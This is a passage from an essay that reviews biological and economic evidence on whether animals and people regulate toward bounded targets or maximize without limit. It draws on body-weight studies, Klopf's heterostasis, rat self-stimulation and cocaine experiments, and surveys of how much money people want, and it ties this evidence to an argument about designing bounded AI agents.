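In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed the term allostasis, or stability through change, for regulation that they thought homeostasis left out. Ramsay and Woods list three claims in Sterling and Eyer's original account. The first is that efficient regulation anticipates needs by drawing on experience. The second is that the level the body defends shifts to suit circumstances, so a person in a stressful environment may maintain a higher blood pressure. The third is that a command centre in the brain coordinates the responses, trading one variable off against another.

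In a fever, the body's target temperature rises. A person with a temperature of 39°C might have a fever or might have spent too long in a hot room, and the body's responses help distinguish the two. Someone overheated by the room sweats and looks for somewhere cooler, while someone developing a fever shivers and reaches for a blanket despite already being warmer than usual. The physiologist Christopher Gordon calls a change in a variable forced when something outside the body causes it and the body's responses oppose it, and regulated when the target has moved and the responses help bring the change about.

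The animals that learned to warm themselves before a dose of alcohol were anticipating its cooling effect. Keramati and Gutkin add that this response had weakened after four days of the cue without alcohol. When the injections resumed, the alcohol cooled the animals more than it had at the end of training. The correction depended on what the animals had learned to expect, so on the first day without alcohol it moved their temperature away from its target.

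Ramsay and Woods think that neither example requires a new theory. Homeostasis never meant a single fixed value, and physiologists already used movable set points in the 1960s. Cannon didn't discuss learning, but an animal that corrects an error before it happens is still protecting the same variable. Both points seem right. Anyone who argues from biology to AI can accept moving targets and learned anticipation, as long as there is a best amount at any given time.

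The third claim is harder to defend, because the evidence now counts against a central controller. In 1973 Carlisle and Ingram warmed and cooled the spinal cords and brains of pigs separately. When they warmed one and cooled the other, the pigs' warming and cooling responses ran at the same time. A single controller comparing one temperature with one set point should never trigger both at once. Many physiologists now think that several independent loops control body temperature, each with its own sensor, response and threshold. The loops seem coordinated because each one changes the core temperature, which affects the others.

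On this view, 37°C is a settling point (Ramsay and Woods call it a balance point), the level at which the influences of all the loops balance. A house could work the same way with a heater that comes on below 19°C and a fan that comes on above 21°C. The temperature would stay near 20°C although neither device was set to that temperature.

Premise 1 doesn't require a stored target. The heater and the fan use energy to oppose disturbances in both directions, unlike a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. They therefore keep the house near a particular temperature, even though no part of the house stores that number. The lack of a stored target matters more for Premise 4, because engineers who write a target into an agent's objective aren't copying a part that anyone has found in the body.

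Ramsay and Woods would reserve the word allostasis for regulation that goes wrong, a narrower meaning than Sterling and Eyer's. They mean three patterns: a response that overcorrects while the disturbance is still present, a response that continues after the disturbance has gone, and responses that work against each other. Armadillos show the first pattern. In air at −5°C they shiver so hard that their temperature rises as much as 3°C above its level in mild conditions, and in one experiment it stayed high for all three hours. Rats on a constant supply of the opioid fentanyl also show it, going from feeling less pain to feeling more than they did before the drug. The rats that never stop drinking salt show the second pattern.

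Ramsay and Woods speculate that many such failures occur when a regulatory system meets a disturbance that its species never encountered during its evolution, such as a purified drug. The armadillo in cold air doesn't obviously fit this explanation. But the failures are well documented, and they show that a system with a best amount doesn't always stop at that amount.

### Three models of body weight

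An adult may eat close to a million kilocalories a year and finish the year at about the same weight. Ramsay and Woods count body fat as a regulated variable and eating as one way the body regulates it. They cite George Collier's experiments, in which rats changed the timing, size and number of their meals when he changed the conditions for getting food, but kept their weight stable. Some animals fatten before migration or hibernation, much as a fever raises body temperature.

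It is much less clear whether people's weight has a target. In *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (2011), Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues compared the main theories. In the set-point model, the brain monitors body fat, chiefly through leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. The brain compares this signal with a target and adjusts hunger and energy use to reduce the difference.

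The settling-point model explains stable body weight without a target. Suppose a man eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and burns 30 for each kilogram he weighs. At 80 kg he burns exactly what he eats. If illness reduces his weight to 70 kg, he burns only 2,100, so his old diet brings him back to 80. If he moves somewhere with richer food and eats 2,700 a day, he rises to 90 kg and stays there. His weight resists disturbance in both places, although nothing in his body represents either weight.

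Speakman proposes a dual-intervention-point model, in which body weight has a lower and an upper limit and the body strongly resists going past either. Weight drifts between these limits with diet and habits. The limits differ between people, partly for genetic reasons.

| Model | After underfeeding | After overfeeding | When food is abundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | Hunger rises and energy use falls until the lost fat returns | Hunger falls and energy use rises until the extra fat goes | Weight stays the same unless the target moves |
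| Settling point | Weight returns on the old diet, without extra hunger | Weight returns on the old diet, without a loss of appetite | Weight rises to a new level and stays there |
| Dual intervention points | Strong resistance only below the lower limit | Strong resistance only above the upper limit | Weight rises, at most to each person's upper limit |

### The feeding studies

In the best-known underfeeding study, run in Minnesota during the Second World War, Keys, Brožek and colleagues kept 32 male volunteers on about half their usual food for 24 weeks. The men lost about a quarter of their weight and became obsessed with food, and when some of them could eat freely again, they ate enormous amounts (*The Biology of Human Starvation*, 1950). Dulloo, Jacquet and Girardier reanalysed the data in *Poststarvation hyperphagia and body fat overshooting in humans* (1997) and found that the men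 kept overeating after regaining all their fat. They seem to have stayed hungry until they had also rebuilt their muscle and other lean tissue.

The men were hungrier than a pure settling-point model predicts. A set point for fat alone doesn't fit either, since they kept eating after they passed it.

The diabetes drug canagliflozin makes people lose sugar in their urine, roughly 360 kilocalories' worth a day, without their noticing. *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?* (Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2016) used the weight changes of 153 patients over a year to calculate how much they were eating. For each kilogram they lost, they ate about 100 kilocalories more a day, while their energy use fell by only 20 to 30 kilocalories a day.

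If the only correction were a fall in energy use of, say, 25 kilocalories a day per kilogram lost, the patients would have had to lose about 14 kg to offset a loss of 360 kilocalories a day. Increased appetite brings the total correction to about 125 kilocalories a day per kilogram, so a loss of about 3 kg is enough. This is strong evidence that appetite responds to weight, because the patients didn't know they were losing calories and weren't dieting. It also counts against a wide zone of indifference just below people's usual weight, unless most of these patients were already close to their lower limit.

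In *Changes in Energy Expenditure Resulting from Altered Body Weight*, Leibel, Rosenbaum and Hirsch (1995) measured how energy use responds to weight loss and weight gain in 18 people with obesity and 23 who had never had it. After a loss of at least 10% of body weight, daily energy use fell by 6 to 8 kilocalories per kilogram of lean tissue. After a gain of 10%, it rose by 8 to 9. For someone with 50 kg of lean tissue, those changes come to between 300 and 450 kilocalories a day. The two groups responded in much the same way, each around its own starting weight, so if people have a set point, it can be a very high one.

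The body resists overfeeding less strongly and less consistently. In *The Response to Long-Term Overfeeding in Identical Twins* (1990), Bouchard, Tremblay and colleagues gave twelve pairs of young men an extra 1,000 kilocalories a day on 84 days out of 100. The men gained 8.1 kg on average, with individual gains ranging from 4.3 to 13.3 kg. Gains varied about three times as much between pairs as within them, which suggests that genes strongly influence the response. The men lost most of the extra weight in the months after the experiment, which is consistent with all three models.

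Leptin also seems to matter more as a signal of shortage than of excess. Children born unable to make it are constantly hungry and become extremely fat, and leptin injections correct this. Most people with obesity already have plenty of leptin. Heymsfield, Greenberg and colleagues gave some of them more in *Recombinant Leptin for Weight Loss in Obese and Lean Adults* (1999), and the weight loss was modest and uneven.

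A fixed set point is hardest to reconcile with how body weight changes when food is abundant. National health surveys found obesity in about 13% of American adults in the early 1960s and about 42% in 2017–2018. Genes can't have changed enough in two generations to explain this. Defenders of the set point reply that modern food or habits have raised it. Leibel's results are consistent with that, but a movable set point predicts very little unless it can be measured independently of weight.

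### Weight regain after GLP-1 drugs

Drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1, such as semaglutide and liraglutide, reduce appetite. Tirzepatide imitates both GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. Millions of people have taken these drugs and many have stopped, so there is now a lot of evidence on what happens when appetite returns.

*Post-cessation Weight Regain After Weight Management Medications* (2026) pooled 17 studies of 3,793 people who had stopped taking the drugs. On average, they regained 7.2% of their body weight. The average was 4.8% after liraglutide, 7.2% after semaglutide and 13.0% after tirzepatide. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and eleven of the studies were retrospective database analyses, so the pooled average is less informative than the best trials.

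*Beyond efficacy* (2026), a review of these drugs, describes two of those trials. In the first, 670 adults lost an average of 20.9% of their weight in 36 weeks on tirzepatide. Half then switched to a placebo without knowing it, and regained 14% in the following year, while those still on the drug lost another 5.5%. Someone who started at 100 kg would have dropped to about 79 kg and returned to about 90 kg, regaining roughly half the loss. In the second trial, people who stopped semaglutide regained about two thirds of their loss in a year. Across studies, people who had lost more regained more, and most of the regain came in the first six months.

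The settling-point model also predicts this regain, because the drug was one of the influences that held weight down and stopping it restores the old balance. The regain therefore doesn't prove that there is a set point. To estimate its speed, suppose people return to their old diet as soon as they stop the drug, that they burn 25 kilocalories a day less for each kilogram they are below their old weight, and that a kilogram of body weight stores about 7,700 kilocalories. They would then regain 0.3% of the remaining loss each day, which comes to about 45% in six months and 69% in a year. This is close to the semaglutide result, even though the calculation assumes no target weight and no extra hunger.

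Adding the appetite response from the canagliflozin study makes the prediction worse. If people ate an extra 100 kilocalories a day for every kilogram they had lost, they would regain about 95% of that weight within six months. Someone who had lost 15 kg would eat an extra 1,500 kilocalories a day at first. Perhaps the appetite response levels off after larger losses, or perhaps people who have lost a lot of weight work hard to resist it. Either way, weight regain after these drugs can't distinguish between the first two models.

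The dual-intervention-point model implies that some people should stop regaining weight before they reach their old weight, and longer trials could test this. In the tirzepatide trial, 16.6% of those on placebo kept at least four fifths of their loss after a year. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (2026) stresses that regain isn't uniform and doesn't mean an immediate return to the starting weight. But *Weight regain following discontinuation of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists in adults* (2026) cites an estimate that people regain about 0.8 kg a month on average and reach their old weight after about a year and a half. That average could include a minority who level off early, and a year of follow-up is too short to identify them.

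Most plausibly, the body resists weight loss fairly strongly and weight gain rather weakly, around a level that can rise over the years. This is a form of regulation, but a poor model for an agent that must not accumulate too much.

### Which variables the body holds

Organisms hold some variables much more tightly than others. Blood concentration stays within 1 or 2%, and core temperature within about half a degree on an ordinary day. Cannon's normal range for glucose spans almost a factor of two. Protein intake fell by a quarter or rose by two thirds when researchers changed the menu. Body weight can be steady for years and still increase by half over a lifetime. Salt intake may have no upper target in people who are never short of it, since the kidneys can usually excrete the surplus.

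Premise 1 is therefore well supported for a short list of internal variables, but doubtful as a claim about everything an organism seeks. The history of human body weight shows that organisms don't always stop before an excess harms them, though Pihlakas may be right that too much of almost anything is harmful.

Even the best examples are variables inside the body, and their stability depends on other things changing, including behaviour. Breathing speeds up to keep blood oxygen steady, and rats rearrange their meals to maintain their weight. A desert antelope may walk one kilometre or thirty for the same drink, and its blood concentration will be much the same afterwards.

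## The opposing view that animals are maximizers

The antelope may have walked thirty kilometres to restore its water, or because drinking is pleasant, with a steady blood concentration as a by-product. The steady concentration is consistent with both explanations. A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, built a theory on the second in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972). Animals, he wrote, "are not homeostats, they are heterostats".

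A homeostat uses feedback to keep its variables steady, whereas a heterostat uses it to push some variable toward its maximum. Klopf called this maximal condition heterostasis. The maximum shifts with circumstances, and he thought living things seldom or never reach it. If he was right, animals keep their temperature and the state of their blood steady as a means to something that has no best amount, and Premise 1 fails as a claim about whole animals.

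### From neurons to whole animals

Klopf started from an analogy between brains and societies. Both are networks whose members keep forming new connections, and can recover after losing many members. He therefore treated a neuron as equivalent to a person. Aristotle had said that all actions aim at happiness, which makes a person a hedonist, so Klopf concluded that a neuron is a hedonist too. Its pleasure is excitation, a voltage change that brings it closer to firing, and its pain is inhibition, the opposite change. He conceded that this reasoning was loose and rested his case on how well the resulting model explained experiments on learning.

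In the model, a neuron learns from what happens after it fires. If more excitation reaches it within a few seconds, the excitatory connections that had just made it fire grow stronger, so the same input is more likely to make it fire again. If inhibition reaches it instead, the inhibitory connections that were active at the time grow stronger, so the same input is less likely to make it fire. The neuron gradually comes to fire when firing brings it excitation. It tends to maximize the excitation it receives minus the inhibition.

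Klopf then argued that if all the parts of a system seek the same goal, the whole plausibly seeks it too. He applied this to families, cities and nations as well as to brains. The inference is weak, because everyone in a tug-of-war pulls as hard as possible and yet the rope may hardly move. Something has to connect the cells' goals with the animal's, and Klopf proposed a command centre in the midbrain and thalamus that controls behaviour and acts to maximize its own excitation.

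Homeostasis is one source of that excitation. According to Klopf, the hypothalamus and the regions connected to it monitor the body. They excite the command centre when a vital variable moves toward its healthy range, inhibit it when the variable moves away, and send no signal once the variable is within that range. An animal that neglects food or water therefore loses excitation. For this reason, Klopf called homeostasis a necessary but not sufficient condition for heterostasis. This was also his explanation for why animals work so hard to maintain homeostasis even though it isn't their primary goal.

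The signal Klopf described is nearly the same as the reward in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, published 42 years later, so a heterostat that received only this signal and discounted the future would behave exactly like a homeostat. Klopf's animals differ because their senses are another source of excitation. New sights and sounds excite the command centre and repeated ones lose their effect, so the animal has to keep looking for new ones. Klopf offered this as an explanation of curiosity. Since no deficit causes the search, the animal can't end it by correcting one.

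Klopf's quarrel with homeostasis therefore comes down to whether animals find things rewarding that correct nothing in the body.

### How Klopf's theory led to reinforcement learning

From 1977 to 1980, the Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to assess Klopf's ideas. Andrew Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher, and Richard Sutton came as a graduate student on Klopf's recommendation. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe reinforcement learning as an outcome of that project in *Reinforcement Learning*, now the field's standard textbook, which they dedicate to Klopf's memory. They recall that he was dissatisfied with explanations of intelligence that relied on seeking an equilibrium, including homeostasis and programs that learn by correcting their errors. Reinforcement learning thus began from a reading of biology opposite to the one Pihlakas recommends.

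The project required finding out whether Klopf's ideas were new. Barto (2019), in an article also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, says the first surprise was that few AI researchers had studied trial-and-error learning, although many believed they had. Most of their programs learned by error correction, in which a teacher supplies the right answer and the program adjusts itself to bring its own answer closer. In trial-and-error learning, the program receives only a measure of how good the result of its action was. Barto compares this to a film critic's rating, which the critic can give without any idea of what a better film would look like.

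The difference affects whether a learner can tell that it has finished. In their report on the project, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (1981), Barto and Sutton distinguish between searches in which the searcher can recognize what it is looking for and searches in which it can't. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a target, so it can detect when the room is warm enough. A program that has scored 7 can't tell whether 8 is possible, so it has a reason to keep trying alternatives even if 7 is the best available. A reinforcement learner therefore keeps searching partly because it doesn't know whether a better score is possible, and that reason would remain even if its objective had a maximum. With Pihlakas's formula, a designer could remove that ignorance by telling the agent that no score exceeds 0.

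Barto and Sutton kept one idea from Klopf, a learning system that wants something and changes its behaviour to maximize a special signal from its environment. They didn't need his neurophysiology. In their 1981 report, they call the components "adaptive elements" and don't try to model real cells. In Klopf's neuron, the same inputs trigger firing and deliver reward, whereas a modern reinforcement learner receives reward as a separate signal.

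Later evidence nevertheless supports Klopf's account of the neuron fairly well. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes experiments in the striatum, a region involved in learning actions, where connections changed lastingly only if a pulse of the chemical dopamine arrived within about ten seconds of the cells' firing. Klopf was roughly right that reward has to follow firing within seconds, but dopamine, not ordinary excitation, seems to deliver it.

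Reinforcement learning works on any signal, including Pihlakas's squared error and Keramati and Gutkin's fall in drive, so its success is not evidence that animals have limitless appetites. Barto and Sutton's 1981 report gives a more careful version of Klopf's claim, in which an animal may directly seek certain sensations as often as possible and survive as a side effect. Whether animals seek any sensation without limit is a question for experiment.

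### Rats that stimulate their own brains

The most striking evidence for a limitless appetite comes from *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954), which found that rats would work for a small electric current in certain parts of the brain. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (1970), James Olds recalls stimulating a rat's brain whenever it entered one corner of an open box. The rat came back sooner after the second pulse than after the first, and after the third it stayed there.

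In later experiments, rats delivered the current themselves by stepping on a pedal. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that a rat stepped on a pedal that delivered no current about 25 times in its first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, rats stepped on it at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times an hour at the best brain sites. Olds and his colleagues sampled 76 points in the midbrain and forebrain. Rats sought stimulation at 36 of them and avoided it at 11.

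Olds had to rule out the possibility that each pulse left behind an irritation that the next one relieved, like scratching an itch, so he trained hungry rats to run a maze with the current as their only reward. On the first run of the first day, they took more than 100 seconds on average. On the first runs of the next three days, they took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds, even though they had not received a pulse since the previous day.

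Olds then tested how long the appetite lasted and found that whether it had a limit depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Another rat, with an electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, and still only 1,000 times when it had the pedal for 24 hours. Olds took this for genuine satiation.

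Rats would also endure pain and hunger for the current. In some cases they crossed a floor that gave them shocks at least twice as painful as those that stopped rats from running for food after a day without it. In another experiment, rats had 45 minutes a day to eat, just enough to stay healthy. When Olds's group offered them brain stimulation in the same period, they gave up food almost entirely and would have starved if the experimenters hadn't stepped in. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied this choice in rats that had to press a bar for their food. Some of the rats with hypothalamic electrodes starved themselves.

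This is the result that best fits Klopf's view, since the animals pursued excitation at the expense of homeostasis. But it also contradicts his claim that homeostasis is necessary for heterostasis, because a rat with an electrode can have the excitation without the food. The rats also had only short mealtimes, and a rat that could eat at any hour wouldn't have faced the same choice.

More recently, *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reported on rats that received continuous stimulation of a reward pathway for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilized within one to three weeks and then rose. According to the paper, this refutes the old belief that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. But the result shows only that the stimulation doesn't abolish hunger, because the rats received it whatever they did and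 never had to choose between it and food.

### A regulator with a bypassed sensor

Olds's objection to the theory that reward is a reduction in drive refutes the version he attacked, but not Keramati and Gutkin's, though he thought he had disproved the theory itself. The version he attacked defined drive as nervous excitation caused by need, and reward as a decline in that excitation. Rats that work to increase the excitation in large parts of their brains refute it. Keramati and Gutkin define drive as the distance from the set points, and a brain could signal a fall in that distance by making some neurons fire more.

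It also suggests an explanation for the rats' behaviour. An animal can't wait for digestion before deciding whether a food is worth eating, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that it estimates the food's effect from taste. The reward is then

r = D(h) − D(h + k̂)

where h is the current state of the body and k̂ is the change that the taste predicts. The body itself changes by some amount k, and the two can differ.

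With the squared drive used earlier, an animal that is 2 units short of food gets a reward of 3 from the first unit and stops after the second. If each portion tastes like one unit but supplies nothing, the animal remains 2 units short, gets a reward of 3 from every portion, and keeps eating for as long as the food lasts. If each portion tastes like one unit but supplies two, and the body is slow to register them, the animal eats two portions and ends up 2 units over.

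In *Absence of satiety during sham feeding in the rat* (1974), Young, Gibbs and colleagues tested how rats eat when food supplies them with nothing. They fitted hungry rats with a tube that could drain the stomach. The rats ate a meal of liquid food and stopped when the tube was closed, but ate almost continuously when it was open and the food ran out as fast as they swallowed it. The rats and the food were the same in both conditions, so the limit on a normal meal must come from signals that food triggers after the rat has swallowed it.

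An electrode might have the same effect by setting off the brain's response to food without any food. Evidence from some sites supports this. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when the current came on also pressed a lever for it at a high rate. Going without food often increased the rate further. *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980) reports that some neurons activated by rewarding stimulation in monkeys also responded when a hungry monkey received food.

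A false signal of food can't fully explain why rats work for the current, because well-fed rats work for it too. By the formula above, an animal that has had enough should find a signal of more food unpleasant. In well-fed rats, the current probably acts on the reward signal itself, after the brain has compared the body with its set points, so hunger and fullness have little influence on the result. The current would then bypass the whole regulator, not only its sensor, and leave a learning system that repeats whatever brings reward, the part that Klopf described well.

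### Why people overeat ultra-processed food

Many people eat industrially made foods that their ancestors never ate. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) admitted twenty adults to a hospital ward for four weeks. Each volunteer spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on minimally processed food, in random order. The researchers served meals matched across the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and let the volunteers eat as much or as little as they liked.

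The volunteers ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other. They rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so seeking more pleasure doesn't obviously explain the difference. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had more calories per gram. Both could have let them take in calories before the gut and brain registered them. They ate almost the same amount of protein on both diets, but the ultra-processed meals contained slightly less protein per calorie. Hall and colleagues estimated that an appetite for protein could account for up to half of the extra eating.

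A smaller trial in Japan (Hamano et al., 2024, *Ultra-processed foods cause weight gain and increased energy intake associated with reduced chewing frequency*) found an even larger effect. Nine overweight men ate about 810 kilocalories a day more during a week of ultra-processed food than during a week without it, and chewed less. Dicken and colleagues (2025) found a milder effect in England, where they gave 55 adults each diet for eight weeks and both diets followed national dietary guidelines. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and about 1% on the ultra-processed one, so processing alone evidently doesn't cause weight gain on every diet.

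None of these volunteers ate without limit. Hall and colleagues served far more food than people needed on both diets, and the volunteers left much of it uneaten. A slow sensor can't be the full explanation either, because the body registers a large lunch by the evening and could reduce dinner to compensate. It seems to do so only partly, which fits the weak resistance to weight gain in the overfeeding studies.

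Pleasure could still influence eating without making the appetite limitless. Suppose every portion of a delicious food brings a bonus of 4 on top of its effect on the drive. For an animal at its set point, the first extra portion raises the drive by 1, the second by 3 and the third by 5. The animal eats two extra portions and then stops, because the third would raise the drive by more than the bonus. Adding a pleasure that serves no bodily need to a regulator moves the point at which the animal stops, and removes that point only if the penalty for excess stops growing.

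### Cocaine, rising intake and steady levels

In *Transition from Moderate to Excessive Drug Intake*, Ahmed and Koob (1998) let rats press a lever for intravenous cocaine. Rats with one hour of access a day took a low and stable amount. Rats with six hours took more and more over the following days. They also took more at the start of each session, and more than the one-hour rats at every dose tested. After a month without the drug, their intake soon climbed again.

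That looks like an appetite without a limit, but the rats' behaviour within a single session looks like regulation. Tsibulsky and Norman (1999), in *Satiety threshold*, noticed that rats leave regular gaps between doses and wait longer after a larger one. They proposed that a rat presses the lever whenever the cocaine in its body falls to a threshold S. A dose d raises the level to S + d, and the body then removes the drug at a rate k. The gap T between doses is the time the level takes to fall back to S:

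T = ln(1 + d/S) / k

The table shows what the formula predicts if the body removes half the drug every 15 minutes. Doses and thresholds are in arbitrary units.

| Dose | Threshold | Minutes between doses | Doses an hour | Total intake an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |

When the experimenter doubles the dose of cocaine, the rat presses for it about half as often, and its total intake hardly changes. A rat that wanted as much cocaine as possible would press as fast as it could at either dose. But if the drug level below which the rat presses again doubles, its intake nearly doubles too.

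The two findings are compatible if long access raises the threshold. Ahmed and Koob suggested that their rats' "hedonic set point" had gone up. *Neurobiological evidence for hedonic allostasis associated with escalating cocaine use* (Ahmed, Kenny and colleagues, 2002) supported this using Olds's method. As rats increased their cocaine intake, they needed a stronger current before they would work for brain stimulation, as if ordinary rewards had become weaker. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea into a model in which each dose corrects a deviation from the set point, but repeated use slowly moves the set point.

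A rat of this kind can be sated within an hour, but its intake has no fixed limit over a month. It regulates its intake throughout, but its own behaviour raises the target, so regulation doesn't keep intake moderate. *Toxicity Associated With Long-term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-administration in the Rat* (Bozarth and Wise, 1985) showed that this can be fatal. Rats had unlimited access to one of the two drugs for 30 days. Those on cocaine took it erratically and excessively, and 90% of them died, compared with 36% of those on heroin.

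Cocaine seeking also differs from hunger when the level of the drug in the body is low. Norman and Tsibulsky (2006), in *The compulsion zone*, found that rats press for cocaine only while that level is between a lower and an upper threshold. Below the lower threshold they lose interest, and a small free dose makes them start again, whereas a hungry animal becomes keener on food the longer it goes without. Rats also work harder for brain stimulation just after receiving some, as *Dopamine and Beyond* notes, so neither appetite seems to begin with a deficit.

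### Wanting and liking

Klopf assumed that animals pursue things because they enjoy them. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. Liking, in their sense, is the pleasure an animal feels when it gets something. Wanting is the pull that a reward or a sign of it exerts on the animal, which can make it work for something it doesn't enjoy.

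Researchers measure how much a rat likes a taste by its facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson described rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats no longer ate on their own and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them by tube. Yet they showed the normal facial signs of pleasure when sugar solution reached their mouths, so they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it.

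Berridge and Valenstein (1991) found that electrically stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat but didn't make them respond to sugar with more pleasure, and sometimes they showed more disgust. Olds's "pleasure centres" may therefore be partly misnamed. A rat that presses a pedal 2,000 times an hour clearly wants the current but may not enjoy it much, so if animals maximize anything in these experiments, it isn't pleasure.

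Wanting can still follow the body's needs closely. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever signaled a squirt of salt solution as strong as the Dead Sea. The rats shrank from the lever, and the researchers then used drugs to make them short of sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt in their new condition. The need for sodium changed what they wanted at once, without new learning.

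The distinction therefore doesn't settle whether animals are maximizers. But it suggests another way regulation could fail, in which drugs sensitize the wanting system so that signs of the drug attract an addict more strongly even as the drug gives less pleasure. This could happen even if the bodily state is normal and the sensor works properly.

### A maximizing drive or a misled regulator

An animal whose hunger is limitless and one that can't sense when it is full can behave identically, but we can tell them apart by restoring the missing signal. When Young and colleagues closed the tube in their rats' stomachs, the rats stopped eating after a normal meal. This is strong evidence that hunger is limited but can look limitless when the body's signal of fullness is missing.

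The other cases are less clear. Overeating of ultra-processed food looks like the result of a regulator that gets poor information and corrects its errors weakly. Self-stimulation at some brain sites bypasses regulation altogether, so it shows more about how the reward system behaves without regulation than about what rats naturally seek. The escalation of cocaine intake fits a regulator with a rising target, but nobody has identified the variable that the rats are supposedly regulating. Researchers infer the set point from the amount the rats take, then use it to explain that amount. A theory that allows an unknown variable with a movable target can fit almost any appetite, so its fit to cocaine intake is weak evidence for it.

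Klopf was right that animals learn by repeating whatever brings a certain signal, and that nothing in this process makes them stop. The case for bounded agents has to take this seriously. The limits come from whatever produces the signal, and they hold only while the signal depends on the state of the body. Feedback from a rat's stomach keeps its appetite moderate, so an electrode or a drain can undo that moderation within minutes without changing the rat's set points.

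His conclusion that whole animals have no limited wants was less well supported. His best remaining example is curiosity, which doesn't seem to involve any bodily variable, so there is no sensor to mislead. In *Discrimination Learning by Rhesus Monkeys to Visual-Exploration Motivation* (1953), Robert Butler shut monkeys in a box with two small doors, each marked with a different colour. A monkey that pushed the correct door could look out at the laboratory for half a minute, and got no other reward. The monkeys learned which colour to choose and kept choosing it day after day.

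## Whether people's wants for money, status and knowledge have limits

Like Butler's monkeys, people work for many things that don't correct a bodily deficit. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) distinguished absolute needs, such as the need for food, which people feel regardless of what others have, from relative needs, which people feel only if meeting those needs puts them above others. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs and prefer to spend their energy on something other than earning money. But he thought relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

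Keynes expected living standards in the richer countries to rise between four and eight times in a century, after which a fifteen-hour week might be enough to keep most people content. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), output per hour in the United States rose more than fourfold between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell by less than 10%, from 1,963 hours to 1,790. Americans took nearly all of the gain as goods and services rather than leisure.

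At least three explanations fit those figures. People may want money without limit, they may want a limited amount that rises as they get richer, or they may want a limited amount and keep earning past it out of habit. All three lead to long working hours, but they predict different behaviour in other circumstances.

| Explanation | If people could have any amount free | After they get what they want | If someone asks how much is enough |
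|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | They take the most on offer | They still want more | They carry on |
| Rising target | They take a limited amount | They come to want more than before | They stop at today's target |
| Habit | They take a limited amount | They want no more but may keep working | They stop |

### How much money people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and to choose how much money they would want in it from the prizes in an imaginary lottery. The prizes rose by factors of ten from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world. Every prize had the same odds because, as Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, large sums usually require long hours,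 risk or even crime, and people might name a smaller sum to avoid these.

Someone with limitless wants should always choose the top prize. Between 8 and 39% of people did so, depending on the country. In 86% of countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. The answers hardly varied with gender, education, social class or the country's level of development. Younger people and people who valued power and success chose the top prize more often. So did people in countries where inequality is accepted and group life gets more emphasis, such as Indonesia, where almost 40% chose it, compared with fewer than 20% in Britain.

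Most people turned down the larger prizes, even though the money was free and they could have given away whatever they didn't need. But the money was imaginary, and a question about an ideal life may lead people to describe the person they would like to be. Choosing the top prize also doesn't prove that a want has no limit. The people who chose it were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they didn't rank helping others higher among their values. Someone who hopes to eradicate a disease could use $100 billion but have no use for another $100 billion.

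Even if the answers are sincere, the limits are very high. Someone who saves $10,000 a year would need a thousand years to save $10 million, ignoring interest. A want with a limit that high is technically satiable, but it would never give this person a reason to stop earning.

### Whether the target rises with income

The lottery question measures what people want now, and a winner might soon want more. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that wants do grow in this way. He used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that listed ten goods, including a second car and a vacation home, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. As Bain recounts in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Easterlin found that people wanted about two more goods than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as incomes rose.

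In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (2024), Bain and Bongiorno went back to the full dataset of 11,865 people. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Bain says Easterlin had analysed selected age groups and years without a clear reason, and had sometimes used education as a stand-in for income even though the surveys recorded income.

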